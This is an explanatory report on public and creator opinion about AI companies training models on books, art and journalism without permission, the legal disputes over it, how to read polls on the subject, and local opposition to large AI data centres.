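# Public Opinion on AI's Use of Creative Works and the Backlash Against Data Centres

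## What are people objecting to, and how is their opinion measured?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, music or video after learning patterns from large collections of existing works. It became a mass product after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Public anger at the companies behind it has since focused on two practices. The companies train their models on books, pictures, songs and journalism, mostly without asking the people who made them. Writers, artists and publishers have led the opposition to this. The companies also build very large data centres, the buildings full of computers on which the models run, often close to people's homes. Opposition to these has been led by residents of the towns and counties where companies want to build.

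### How companies train a model

Training a language model means setting the values of an enormous set of numbers, called parameters or weights. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2025), a background paper for state lawmakers, describes the steps. Software cuts text into tokens, fragments about the size of a syllable or a short word, and turns each into a number. The model predicts the next token from a run of earlier ones. The software measures the error, then adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next prediction. After a vast number of these corrections, the model can continue almost any passage in fluent prose. For many image generators, developers instead add random noise to captioned pictures and train the model to remove it, until it can turn pure noise into a new picture that fits a caption.

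Each training example changes a model's weights only a little, so companies want a great many. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly learned from about 10 trillion words, equivalent to 100 million books of 100,000 words each. Quality matters too, and edited, published writing is some of the best material available. Much of the rest comes from programs that copy web pages in bulk. One such collection, Common Crawl, holds more than 300 billion pages. Developers then filter the copies and often remove the authors' names. Creators most often ask for consent, credit and compensation, and this way of gathering data includes none of them.

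A trained model stores weights, not copies of the books it was trained on. It can still memorise a distinctive or often-repeated passage, meaning that it can reproduce the passage word for word. There also seems to be no practical way to remove one book from a trained model, because what it learned from the book may be spread across billions of weights. This is a large part of why creators care about being asked before their work is used for training.

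Some AI companies pay for training material. Schneider, Zimmerman and Curylo (2026), in *Working Group on Scholarly Content & Generative AI*, a white paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, list deals between OpenAI and the Associated Press and between Microsoft and the publisher HarperCollins. The HarperCollins deal is opt-in, meaning a book is used for training only if its author agrees, in return for a fee of a few thousand dollars. Under an opt-out rule, the company may use the book unless the author objects. Licences can also earn authors very little. Schneider and colleagues work through a hypothetical $5 million deal covering a decade of Cambridge University Press titles, in which each book would earn about $7 at the 20% royalty on offer. They write that most training has happened without any licence, and that the companies explain this by saying it is slow and expensive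 to negotiate with so many separate owners. Some developers have used "shadow libraries", online archives of hundreds of thousands of books, some of them included without permission.

The legal dispute is over whether a company needs the owner's permission to copy a work for training, and as of December 2026 no final court in the United States, Britain or the European Union has settled it. American companies rely on fair use, a doctrine that allows some unlicensed copying depending on the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user took, and the effect on the work's market. Two federal judges in California accepted that defence for language models in June 2025, on somewhat different reasoning. In September 2026 an appeals court in Philadelphia rejected it for Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal search engine on a competitor's summaries. That case did not involve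 generative AI, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). A judge in Manhattan is handling the combined suits by authors and newspapers against OpenAI and Microsoft. In late November the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) reported that both sides had finished their written arguments and that the court had yet to set a hearing. Britain's government dropped its preference for an opt-out rule on 18 March 2026, as the chair of the culture committee recalls in the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026). It has not said what it will do instead, so commercial developers who copy works in Britain still generally need a licence. The EU already has an opt-out rule, a 2019 exception that lets anyone mine text and data they can lawfully access unless the owner has reserved the right. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion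 of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the EU's top court in November that training does copy works and that the exception can cover it, but the judges do not have to follow that advice.

### What a data centre is

Data centres held email, bank records and films long before generative AI, and most people have never had a reason to notice one. AI made them larger, because training a large model takes thousands of chips working on the same job, close enough together to exchange results constantly. Training GPT-4 reportedly used about 25,000 chips for nearly 100 days. Answering users' questions afterwards takes more chips, running day and night.

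Clark and Halsey (2026), in *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?*, compare a site drawing 100 megawatts to 90,000 homes, and they call that capacity relatively modest. The Stargate campus under construction in Abilene, Texas, has a planned capacity of 1.2 gigawatts, twelve times as much, which at the same rate is about a million homes. The companies that build the largest sites, chiefly Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, go by the name of hyperscalers. (Clark and Halsey use the word for the buildings.)

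Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat, and evaporating water is a cheap way to remove it. In July 2022, while training an AI model, a Microsoft data centre in Iowa used 11.5 million gallons of water, enough to fill about 17 Olympic swimming pools, and an estimated 110 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Operators can instead use sealed cooling loops with mechanical chillers, which saves water but usually takes more power. Data centres use their land for computer halls, cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations, and companies like to have room to expand.

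Grid connections for data centres are harder to get than land. A utility has to find the generating capacity, transformers and high-voltage lines for a customer that uses as much power as a city, which can take years. Clark and Halsey think this holds the big operators back more than local opposition does. It also helps explain why developers have been converting closed paper mills, aluminium smelters and glass factories, which once used a lot of power.

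### AI harm and company conduct

People who dislike AI's use of creative works or the building of data centres may be objecting to the technology or to the companies selling it. An AI harm is a bad effect of the technology itself, whichever company runs it, while company conduct is how AI firms behave. An illustrator losing commissions to an image generator is an AI harm, because it would still happen if the developer had paid for every picture in the training set. Downloading pirated books to avoid buying them is company conduct, since a model trained on purchased copies would write just as well.

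Judge William Alsup made a similar distinction in June 2025, in a suit by authors against Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He held that training on the books was fair use but building a library of pirated copies was not, according to the headline of Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025). Anthropic later agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement, which Koopman's *Anthropic payout piles pressure on UK ministers in AI copyright row* (2026) describes as a record. Alsup was deciding only what is lawful, though, and many people would consider training without permission wrong even if a court found it lawful.

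The strain that AI data centres' electricity use puts on a regional grid is an AI harm, because it would exist whoever owned them. Hiding a project from residents until officials have nearly approved it is company conduct. A rough test is whether the complaint would still apply to the most scrupulous company possible.

Some complaints are hard to classify. A household's electricity bill may rise because AI demand has outrun supply, or because one company has got a utility to spread the cost of its connection across other customers, and the bill looks the same either way. It is also debatable whether noise from a data centre's cooling fans is a harm of AI, since the fans would make the same noise if the building stored photographs.

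### How to read a poll

A poll estimates what a population thinks by questioning a sample of it, and it works to the extent that the sample resembles the population. Some pollsters draw people at random, for instance from a list of home addresses. Others use an online panel of volunteers, which is cheaper, and weight the answers, counting some respondents more heavily so that the sample matches the population on known traits. Both kinds of survey are labelled "representative".

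For Clark and Halsey's own survey, the polling company YouGov questioned 2,247 registered voters from its volunteer panel in December 2025 and weighted their answers by gender, age, race, education, party identification and past vote. The weights ran from 0.1 to 4.4, so one person's answer could count 44 times as much as another's. Weighting corrects only for the traits a pollster has measured. If people who join online panels are keener on technology than the public, some of that difference will remain after weighting. This could affect the results, because regular AI users in this survey were about 20% more supportive of data centres than other people.

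The margin of error covers only the error that comes from chance in who is sampled. For a percentage near the middle of the scale, the usual 95% margin is about 0.98 divided by the square root of the number of respondents. With 1,000 people that is 3.1 points, meaning that if a pollster repeated the poll many times, about 95 in 100 results would fall within 3.1 points of the true figure. Uneven weights widen the margin. The formula gives 2.1 points for 2,247 people, but Clark and Halsey report 2.3 because their weights make the sample only about as precise as an unweighted sample of 1,800. They also warn that their margin leaves out errors from who joins the panel and who declines to answer.

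The margin of error is larger for a change between two polls than for either poll alone, because both have sampling error. For two polls of 1,000 people, taken a year apart with the same question and method, the margin on the difference is about 4.3 points. If one answer goes from 49% to 61%, the change is nearly three times that margin, and opinion has almost certainly moved. If another goes from 42% to 39%, opinion may not have moved, since chance alone would produce a gap of three points or more about one time in six.

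Estimates for small groups within a poll are even less certain. Roughly a tenth of American registered voters live in Texas, so a Texas figure from Clark and Halsey's survey probably rests on a little over 200 people, with a margin of error near 7 points. They found that opposition differs little between the big states, but their data are also consistent with a gap of several points.

A survey's sponsors help decide whom to ask, what to ask and whether to publish. The California committee's paper cites a 2024 survey in which 75% of 300 entertainment industry leaders said generative AI had already eliminated or consolidated jobs at their companies. The consulting firm CVL Economics ran it in collaboration with the Animation Guild and other groups whose members stand to lose work to AI. Their involvement doesn't make the figure false. The survey also sampled executives rather than working artists.

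The wording of a question can change a poll's result by more than the margin of error. People may support data centres nationally but oppose one near their home, so a question about "your local area" measures something different from a question about national policy. The answer options also matter. In Clark and Halsey's survey, more than a quarter of people chose "not sure" and over 60% were opposed, which leaves fewer than 15% in favour. Net support, the percentage in favour minus the percentage opposed, was therefore below minus 45. If the survey had left out "not sure", both support and opposition would have looked larger without anyone changing their mind.

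Most survey evidence about causes is correlational. AI users in Clark and Halsey's sample were more favourable towards data centres, but that could be because using AI improves people's opinion of them, because people who already like technology try AI sooner, or because younger people are more likely both to use AI and to favour data centres. A survey experiment avoids this problem by randomly giving respondents different wordings or scenarios. The groups are then alike on average in everything else, so a gap between their answers larger than chance would plausibly produce can be attributed to the wording or scenario.

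Clark and Halsey also ran an experiment of this kind. Everyone read how much water and electricity the Iowa site had used. A random third also read that the water would fill 17 Olympic pools or supply seven golf courses for a month, and another third read that the electricity would run 100,000 homes or a new aluminium smelter. The comparisons made little difference to the answers, although some commentators believe the public fears data centres because it lacks this kind of context. With about 750 people in each group, however, the experiment would probably have missed an effect smaller than five or six points. Every group also read the raw figures, so we can't tell whether reading about 11.5 million gallons had already put people off.

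## What do surveys show about training AI on books and art?

More Americans oppose training AI on copyrighted material than accept it, and a large minority are unsure. In early May 2024, YouGov (2024) asked nearly 13,000 US adults whether AI companies should be free to train their models on "the open internet", and reminded them that this includes large amounts of copyrighted data. About 44% said they should not, 20% said they should, and 36% weren't sure. Among those who gave an opinion, 69% were opposed. YouGov ran the question online in its Daily Questions series and weighted the sample by gender, age, race, education, region and party. The margin of error was about one point.

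It's hard to tell what the 44% would want instead. "The open internet" covers a newspaper's articles, a stranger's holiday photos and a novel posted without the author's permission. Someone could also object to companies using this material for free but accept a paid licence. Polls that ask separately about permission, payment and credit are more informative.

### Permission

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Australia AI copyright fight* that AI companies, including Anthropic, have been offering billions of dollars of data-centre spending in return for an exception that would let them train on Australian work without asking. The polling firm RedBridge Group surveyed 1,524 Australian citizens through online panels between 8 and 10 October 2026 for the Australian Recording Industry Association (ARIA), which represents record labels. According to ARIA's *Four in five Australians say don't change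 copyright laws for big tech*, 78% would keep the rule that AI companies must ask before they use Australian creative work, even if some companies then trained their models elsewhere. Another 9% would change the law.

In a RedBridge survey, 74% said creators should have the right to decide whether their work is used to train AI, and 12% said they should not. When asked about an AI company that gives national security as its reason for using the work, 78% thought it should still need permission. The margin of error is about 3.3 points, too small to change either majority.

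The record labels have an obvious interest in the answer, but the main question did mention that keeping the rule could lead some companies to train elsewhere. That sounds much less alarming than the country losing billions of dollars, and people may not have given it much weight. Talbot Mills Research's *Consolidated findings* (2026), a summary of surveys and focus groups for the Australian group SafeAI, offers some support for this. In May 2026 the firm ran six online focus groups with 34 people in total. Many found it abstract to discuss companies training offshore while Australian creators go unpaid, and they struggled to separate where the training happens from who bears the cost.

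But the same groups did not want to weaken copyright law to attract investment. Many thought doing so would not affect whether the companies came, and some recalled how Google had behaved over paying for news. A few, mostly men, argued that technology companies would get around any rule, so the country might as well have the investment. Thirty-four people are too few to show how common each view is, but their reasons suggest that a blunter RedBridge question would still have found more people for the permission rule than against it.

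British opinion on scraping has barely changed since 2024. YouGov (2024) asked 5,406 British adults on 18 October 2024 under what circumstances AI companies should be able to "scrape" content from publishers and artists, which it explained as automatically extracting the content to teach AI models "how to create similar content". YouGov (2026) put the same question to 9,816 adults on 7 March 2026, and none of the five answers gained or lost more than four points. Between the two surveys, the government held a consultation, Parliament argued over the issue at length, and the creative industries led what Mishcon de Reya, a London law firm, describes as a sustained campaign. A four-point change is more than chance would explain with samples this big, but it is small after seventeen months of campaigning.

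### Do people think the companies already have permission?

Americans are split on how often AI companies have permission from copyright holders for the content they train on. In YouGov's May 2024 survey, 28% thought rarely or never, 22% thought always or usually, and the other half were in between or unsure. The 22% are mostly wrong, since most training has happened without a licence. Adults under 30 were more likely than those 65 and over to think the companies always have permission (13% to 4%).

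People who think the companies have already asked permission may see nothing wrong in letting them carry on. Support for training may therefore rest partly on a mistake, and opposition could grow as people find out. This is a guess, because YouGov ran no experiment to test it. Many writers do not know whether AI developers have used their own work. The figure was 77% in a survey of 13,574 members of Britain's Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, Publishers Weekly reports.

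YouGov also asked who was more likely to win the lawsuits, regardless of respondents' own opinions. Copyright owners were chosen by 40% and AI companies by 18%, while 14% thought the two sides equally likely to win and 28% were unsure. People with college degrees were more certain than those without, but both groups leaned towards copyright owners. Both sides have since won cases.

### Payment

Support is stronger for making AI companies pay for the content they have used from creators. In a YouGov survey of 2,221 UK adults for Cambridge University Press & Assessment, 67% backed this and 9% said companies should not have to pay, according to InPublishing's *Cambridge University Press & Assessment releases survey results*. That leaves about a quarter with no firm view. Answers were similar across age groups and regions.

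Cambridge University Press' *Public back firms paying for content to train AI models* describes public support as overwhelming, but the publisher sponsored the survey and would earn money from licences. The majority is probably real, though the question is easy to agree with. It concerns the principle that a company should pay for what it uses, and the published summary gives no price and doesn't mention that chatbot users might end up covering the cost. Some people in focus groups that Talbot Mills Research held in June 2026 did consider this, and accepted that subscribers might pay more. They still thought the companies that profit should pay, rather than taxpayers or users directly.

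The most popular idea in the Australian groups in May was a hypothetical scheme modelled on radio, in which AI companies would pay a capped fee that would go to artists. All six groups saw it as a fair compromise, and several people compared it to Spotify. Under a scheme like that, artists would be paid but wouldn't necessarily have a veto, since radio stations don't ask each singer for permission before playing a song.

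This seems to conflict with the 78% in the RedBridge poll who would keep the permission rule. Talbot Mills Research concluded that people were open to a workable compromise rather than defending the existing copyright system. The results probably differ because the two exercises offered different options. RedBridge asked people whether to keep or change the present rule, and most chose to keep it. Talbot Mills let its groups consider compensation without individual consent, and they liked that too. A survey that offered all three options to a representative sample would show how many of the 78% care mainly about consent and how many would accept compensation instead.

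Participants also had practical doubts about payment. They wondered who would police companies based overseas, and how anyone would work out a fair share when a single creator's work is a tiny part of the training data. One asked whether each creator would get "like, one cent", a reasonable question given the hypothetical $7 per book for the Cambridge titles. The groups still supported compensation, but wanted more detail before they would trust it.

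### Credit and disclosure

The best-known American figure on crediting sources dates from February 2024, when Pew Research Center surveyed 10,133 US adults from a panel that it recruits by randomly sampling home addresses. Pew found that 54% thought programs like ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E need to credit the sources they rely on for their responses, 14% thought they don't, and about a third weren't sure.

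Pew got firmer answers to more specific questions. When asked about a program that gives information matching what a journalist wrote almost word for word, 75% of respondents thought it should have to credit its sources, and only 19% were unsure. Two thirds wanted credit for an image in the style of a current artist, and nearly as many wanted it for text in the style of a famous author who died long ago. But 60% also wanted credit for a summary of facts about the US population, which no artist owns. Many respondents were probably expressing a general belief that you should say where you got something, so their answers are weak evidence about whether they see training as taking someone's property.

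Disclosing training data is different from crediting sources, because a company could publish a list of every book it trained on and still never name one in an answer. None of these polls included a question directly about whether companies should have to publish such a list. When Talbot Mills Research asked the 34 people in its May groups which safeguards would most increase their trust in AI, labels on AI-generated content and openness about AI's part in decisions by businesses or government both ranked highly. Both safeguards concern what happens after training, so neither is good evidence of support for disclosing training data, although people who favour them would plausibly favour disclosure too.

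### What happens when technology companies pay for the poll

A poll of British voters in early 2026 found net support of +14 for letting AI models learn from "publicly available online content", with websites, blogs, news articles, forums and images as the examples. Freshwater Strategy ran the poll for the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association for technology companies, which reported the result in a press release of 9 February, *British Voters Back AI-Friendly Copyright Reform to Allow Research and Training* (2026). A net figure alone doesn't show how many voters were unsure. Plus 14 could mean 57% for and 43% against, or 40% for and 26% against with a third unsure.

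The table shows this alongside the other polls. Its last column gives net support for the rule AI companies would prefer, so a negative number means the public leaned towards the creators.

| Poll | Country and date | Sponsor's business | What people had to judge | Net support for the companies' side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | US, May 2024 | None named | Training on the open internet, including copyrighted data | −24 |
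| CCIA | Britain, February 2026 | Technology | Models learning from publicly available online content | +14 |
| InPublishing | Britain | Publishing | Making companies pay for content they have used | −58 |
| ARIA | Australia, October 2026 | Recorded music | Keeping the permission rule, even if some companies train elsewhere | −69 |

The closest comparison is between YouGov's American poll and the one from CCIA, which represents technology companies, since both concern material that anyone can open in a browser. Their results differ by 38 points. YouGov reminded people that much of this material is under copyright, while CCIA's summary of its question doesn't mention copyright or permission. The summary also says that models "learn", a milder word than "scrape" and "extract" in YouGov's British question. CCIA's list of examples may matter more than the verb, because it includes forums and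 blogs, which are full of writing that nobody expects payment for, and leaves out novels, songs and films.

Some of the gap could also come from differences between the two countries, or from the 21 months between the polls. Only a survey experiment could show how much of the gap the wording caused, and none of these firms ran one.

The technology companies' summary also claims more than the poll question supports. Its headline presents support for models learning from public web pages as support for "copyright reform", which would have to cover protected books and music to satisfy the companies. Freshwater Strategy (2026), describing the same poll, writes that a majority of voters worry about being at a disadvantage without AI tools. CCIA attributes that worry to 69% of AI users, who are 68% of voters. That is 47% of all voters, so the worry is a majority view only if some people who don't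 use AI share it. The release also argues that voters' concerns about privacy and security count against rules that make firms share sensitive information. But voters worried about privacy are more likely to be thinking of their own messages than of a company's list of books.

Both industries published when the results would be useful to them. The British release came out five weeks before ministers' deadline to report on copyright and AI. The Australian one came out a week after the leaders of a parliamentary committee on AI had said, according to ARIA, that copyright law wasn't working. ARIA's chief executive, Annabelle Herd, then said that Australians had rejected all of the AI industry's best arguments, but the release reports questions on only two of them, companies training elsewhere and national security.

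Official consultations can't replace polls, because they are open to anyone and attract the people with the most at stake. TechRadar nonetheless reported that 3% of "the public" backed the British government's plan, when the figure was 3% of respondents to the government's consultation.

### How much people have heard, and how many don't know

The share of people without an opinion varies widely between questions. It was 36% in the American poll on the open internet, about a quarter in the British poll on payment, and 13% in the Australian poll on the permission rule. The subject accounts for some of this. When King's College London surveyed 2,000 people in the UK in April 2026 on general statements about AI, such as whether it will improve their lives, between a quarter and a third answered "don't know" to each one.

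People seem surer about what AI makes than about what it learns from. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April survey of 1,082 American adult citizens, 50% thought it unacceptable for filmmakers to have AI write the script, 33% thought it acceptable, and only 16% were unsure. People can judge a film script without knowing how a model works, but to answer the question about the open internet they have to picture a process that few have seen. Questions about whether a company should get permission, or pay, are also easier to answer, because most people already have a view on using other people's things without asking and can apply it to AI. This may be one reason why the creative industries' polls produce such large majorities, apart from any slant in the wording.

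In each focus group that Talbot Mills Research ran in June 2026, at least half the participants had heard that companies train AI on creative work without permission or payment, and the firm thought awareness was rising. Participants also expressed their views a little more sharply than the May groups had. One felt sorry for creative people who spend years on their work "just to get ripped off by AI".

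In a January 2026 survey of 2,010 Australian adults by the same firm, copyright ranked low among 17 possible worries about AI. Copyright issues from training concerned 72% of respondents, but every worry on the list concerned between 66% and 84%. Copyright tied for twelfth, behind scams, faulty answers, lost jobs and AI content replacing the work of musicians and artists (74%). When people named their worries unprompted, they mostly mentioned jobs, misinformation and privacy. The majorities for permission and payment are large, but much of this support may only show up when a pollster raises the subject.

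### Age, party and AI use

Political party makes little difference to opinion on AI training in the United States. In YouGov's May 2024 poll, 43% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans said companies should not be allowed to train on the open internet, while 24% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans said they should. Roughly a third of each party was unsure, compared with 36% of the whole sample, so people outside the two parties must have been unsure more often.

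Australian voters also agree across party lines. RedBridge asked whether people would be more or less likely to support a party that keeps the permission requirement, and 52% said more likely while 14% said less likely. The net figure was +46 among Labor voters, +43 among Greens, +36 for the conservative Coalition and +29 for the right-wing populist One Nation. Questions like this exaggerate how many votes are at stake, because people are considering one issue by itself. Figures for smaller parties are also less precise, since a party with a tenth of the sample would have only about 150 respondents. At least 65% of every age, gender, income and education group supported keeping the rule.

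Opinion differs much more by AI use, at least in the technology companies' poll. CCIA reports net support of +37 among AI users for letting models learn from online content, compared with +14 for the population as a whole. If AI users are the 68% of voters who have tried AI assistants, net support among the other 32% must be about −35, more than 70 points lower.

The association concludes that the case for friendlier rules will get stronger as AI use grows. But as with data centres, people who already liked the technology may have started using it earlier, in which case later users will be more sceptical than the first. Answers to YouGov's British question about scraping also hardly changed over seventeen months in which, by the association's account, AI use was growing, which doesn't fit the prediction well.

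Many people who support AI also want permission rules. In the RedBridge poll, a third of Australians supported AI companies training models in Australia. Of these supporters, 71% would still keep the permission requirement, compared with about 81% of everyone else, an estimate based on the overall figure. Supporters were more likely than the whole sample to think creators should decide whether their work goes into training (82% against 74%), probably because the other two thirds included more people with no opinion.

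## Do writers and artists want the same rules as the wider public?

Writers and artists mostly want the same rules as the wider public, but they want them in larger numbers and with more conditions. The biggest survey of creators comes from the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS), which collects payments for British writers. It received 13,574 responses in the summer of 2024. *A Brave New World*, the ALCS report, found that 91% thought AI developers should ask their permission before training on their work, and only 3% thought this unnecessary. Credit mattered to 87%, and 96% wanted payment even if they got no credit.

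ALCS emailed the survey to its members and promoted it on social media, so the writers most worried about AI were probably the most likely to reply. Writing was the main occupation of only about four in ten respondents, and 43% were 65 or older. Most had no evidence that AI had affected them personally, and only 8% believed a model had been trained on their work, but they still wanted a say.

### What would writers agree to?

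Writers are less sure about licensing than the headline figures suggest. ALCS asked whether they would want to take part if it could secure compensation for training where individual licences weren't practical, and 81% said yes. Later in the survey, it asked whether they would be happy to support a licence permitting AI companies to train on their works, and 48% said yes, 17% said no and 35% weren't sure. ALCS put the first result in its summary and the second in the data tables at the back.

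A writer can want a share of the money if training is going to happen and still prefer that it didn't. Some respondents worried that taking the money would look like approval, and one wrote, "I do not want to train AI to take my job". Another cared more about the right to refuse than about payment. Seventy-two percent expected to be able to opt out of any scheme ALCS might run.

Novelists gave similar answers the following year. Clementine Collett, a researcher at Cambridge, surveyed 258 published novelists and 74 literary agents and publishing professionals between February and May 2025. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reports that 86% of all respondents preferred an opt-in rule with payment. Among the novelists, 48% wanted a union or writers' society to handle the licensing, the most popular arrangement, and 93% said they would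 probably or definitely opt out if Britain adopted an opt-out rule instead.

### Who owns a style, and what is fair pay?

Visual artists disagree about both. *Foregrounding Artist Opinions* (Lovato, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 459 artists in 2023, recruiting about half through social media, flyers and artists' groups and the rest through a commercial survey panel. The artists largely agreed on disclosure, and 80% thought developers should have to reveal in detail which images they train on.

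The researchers then asked each artist to imagine that someone else had used AI to make a picture recognisably in the artist's style. Of the artists, 41% agreed that the picture should belong to the imitated artist and 36% disagreed. In separate questions, 39% thought it should belong to the person who used the model, with 42% against, and 27% thought it should belong to the model's makers, with 57% against. Artists who had made art with AI were more likely to favour the user and less likely to favour the imitated artist.

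Members of the public seem torn between the same two groups. In *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art*, Lima and Redmiles (2024) asked 432 laypeople who should count as the author and rights-holder of AI-generated images, and they most often named the model's users and the artists whose work had gone into training. The comparison is loose, because the laypeople judged images from an art competition, while Lovato's artists imagined copies of their own style.

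Lovato and colleagues asked the artists which payment arrangements on a list would be fair. About 37% chose some form of payment to themselves, such as a flat fee (12%) or a share of the developer's profits (11%). Another 18% would donate their work. The most common answer, at 23%, was that the artist didn't need to profit but didn't want for-profit companies to profit either, a condition that concerns who runs the model rather than the technology.

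In Lovato and colleagues' survey, half the artists chose an answer that involved no payment, but only 29% of all answers included a condition about who profits. The rest of that half would donate their work or had no need of the money. Lovato and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they describe half the artists as not needing compensation but caring about who profits.

Many of Lovato's artists would forgo payment, while 96% of the ALCS writers wanted it. Differences in the questions probably explain much of this gap. ALCS asked writers only whether they would want to be paid, and it is hard to see why anyone would say no. Lovato's artists could choose to keep companies from profiting, but only by giving up a fee. That survey was also open to anyone who identified as an artist, including people who don't depend on art for a living.

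### What consent involves

Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 paid designers, artists, writers and programmers for *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*. All of them wanted payment and almost all wanted to be asked for consent, but several didn't want credit. Some thought they were too little known for credit to matter. Others didn't want their names attached to whatever users might generate, and one designer gave the example of far-right images. The sample was small and recruited through personal contacts and a freelancing website, so it can't show how common these views are.

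For some of them, consent depended on how good the models were. One software engineer was fairly comfortable with companies using their code because the tools weren't yet very powerful, but would be much more reluctant if AI could threaten their job prospects. Kyi and colleagues therefore recommend that companies ask for consent again as the technology advances.

Consent also means less to someone who can't afford to refuse. Several employees thought their employer could do what it liked with work it had paid for, and some didn't mind. They were more protective of personal projects. One product designer was indifferent about designs made for work but "would be mad" if a company trained AI on their personal ones.

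Some artists doubt that developers would respect a refusal. In *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), an interview study of queer artists, one participant saw no use in an opt-out for this reason. Another thought a model trained with consent would be more ethical, and compared training without it to "tracing", which fan artists condemn as copying. Not all participants thought consent would settle their ethical objections.

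Permission to train a model also doesn't settle what users may do with it. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026), a paper from Sony AI, cites the craze in early 2025 for redrawing pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Imitating a style doesn't usually infringe copyright, so a creator who is concerned about imitation needs terms that cover the model's output as well as its training.

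### Writers who use AI and writers who don't

Writers who use AI think far better of it than those who don't. *AI and the Writing Profession* (2025), a survey of 1,190 writing professionals by the American ghostwriting agency Gotham Ghostwriters and the author Josh Bernoff, found that 61% used AI tools. Bernoff's *AI writer survey results; analyzing royalties; neuroscientific sneakers* (2025) reports that 57% of the advanced users thought AI was a positive force for the profession, compared with 3% of non-users.

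Professionals who use AI and those who don't disagree much less about theft. Of all professionals, 81% were worried about "content theft", so even if every non-user was worried, at least 69% of users were too. Someone worried about theft could still prefer a remedy other than a permission rule, but Lovato and colleagues found that artists familiar with AI art were more likely than others to want developers to disclose their training data.

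Writers who use AI aren't necessarily glad it exists, either. ProCopywriters' *Copywriter Survey 2026* (2026) covers 573 British commercial writers, of whom 74% use generative AI and 64% would erase it if they could. At least 38% must therefore both use it and want it gone. Some may feel they need it to keep up with competitors.

How much writers use AI seems to depend on what they write. Only a third of the Cambridge novelists used it, mainly for tasks such as looking up information. The highest rate in the Gotham survey was 84%, among people who write "thought leadership", meaning articles that promote someone's expertise (Publishers Weekly, *New Report Examines Writers' Attitudes Toward AI*, 2025).

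### The British government's consultation

The best-known figures on what creators want come from a UK government consultation held from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. The government set out four options for AI training and said it preferred option 3. The table shows the responses of the roughly 10,000 people and organisations who replied through its website, as reported in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The last column shows a later count from the government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which includes preferences sent by email.

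| Option | What it would do | Online responses | Including emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leave the law as it is | 7% | 10% |
| 1 | Strengthen copyright and require licences in all cases | 88% | 81% |
| 2 | Let anyone train on copyrighted work, with no opt-out | 0.5% | Very few |
| 3 | Let anyone train unless the owner opts out, with more transparency | 3% | 3% |

Options 0 and 1 are similar, because Britain already requires a licence for most commercial copying and many supporters of option 1 were content with that law. They wanted developers to disclose which works they had used, so that owners could enforce the law. About nine in ten respondents therefore wanted to keep the licence requirement in some form.

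The respondents chose to take part, so this doesn't mean that nine in ten British people agree. If creators were 5% of the population but fifty times as likely as anyone else to respond, they would account for 72% of responses. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology says the result partly reflects the large response from creators.

The lopsided result comes mainly from who chose to reply, and organised campaigns had a smaller effect. More than 3,000 responses followed templates that interested groups had circulated. Even if all of these came through the website and backed option 1, removing 3,000 of them would lower its share only from 88% to about 83%.

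Consultations are better for collecting objections than for measuring opinion, and this one drew two that contradict each other. Creators' groups said that opting out would be burdensome for individuals and impossible for large bodies of work, so most work would stay available to AI companies by default. Several developers predicted that so many owners would opt out that the exception would be useless. The government said it couldn't tell which would happen. The Cambridge finding that 93% of novelists intended to opt out supports the developers' prediction, but opting out is harder in practice, because novelists can put a notice on their own websites but not on every copy of their books elsewhere online.

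In its March 2026 report the government dropped its preference for option 3, citing strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence and fast-moving developments abroad. It didn't adopt option 1 either. It said it would develop best practice on transparency with industry, but would not change copyright law until it was confident that a reform would work. It also decided not to intervene in the licensing market for now, or to change the law on models trained overseas, which include most large models. This leaves creators with something close to option 0 for the time being.

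### Where creators and the public differ

The table sets creators' answers beside the nearest equivalents from polls of the public. The questions differ, so the gaps are only rough.

| Demand | Creators | Wider public |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | 91% of British writers (ALCS) | 78% of Australians (RedBridge) |
| Payment | 96% of British writers (ALCS) | 67% of UK adults (YouGov) |
| Credit | 87% of British writers (ALCS) | 54% of Americans (Pew) |
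| Disclosure of training data | 80% of artists (Lovato and colleagues) | No direct question |

Much of the gap on permission comes from undecided respondents. Among those with an opinion, 97% of the ALCS writers and 90% of the Australians wanted the companies to ask permission. The figures on credit are harder to compare, because Pew's respondents were thinking about whether a chatbot should name its sources, and the writers about their own names.

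Creators and the public seem to disagree most clearly about the right to refuse. The Australian focus groups liked the radio-style scheme, which wouldn't necessarily give artists a veto. Most ALCS writers would join a collective scheme too, but nearly three quarters expected to be able to leave it. The focus groups were small, and nobody appears to have put the same choice to creators and the public in one survey. If the difference is real, a compulsory scheme could look fair to most voters but be unacceptable to many of the creators it paid.

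## Why do people object to AI trained on creative works, and does it change what they buy?

Polls show which rules people want for AI training but not why, and different objections call for different remedies. A rule requiring permission would satisfy someone who is angry that companies used work without asking, but not someone who thinks a machine can't make art.

### Whom do people see as the author?

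Lima and Redmiles studied the public's reasoning by holding an online exhibition of AI art with 432 American volunteers. Of these, 95 made a picture with the image generator DALL-E 3 and then judged it. Another 169 did the same and then judged four pictures by other people. The remaining 168 only judged pictures. The makers of the ten highest-scoring pictures each won $25 and a place in an online gallery.

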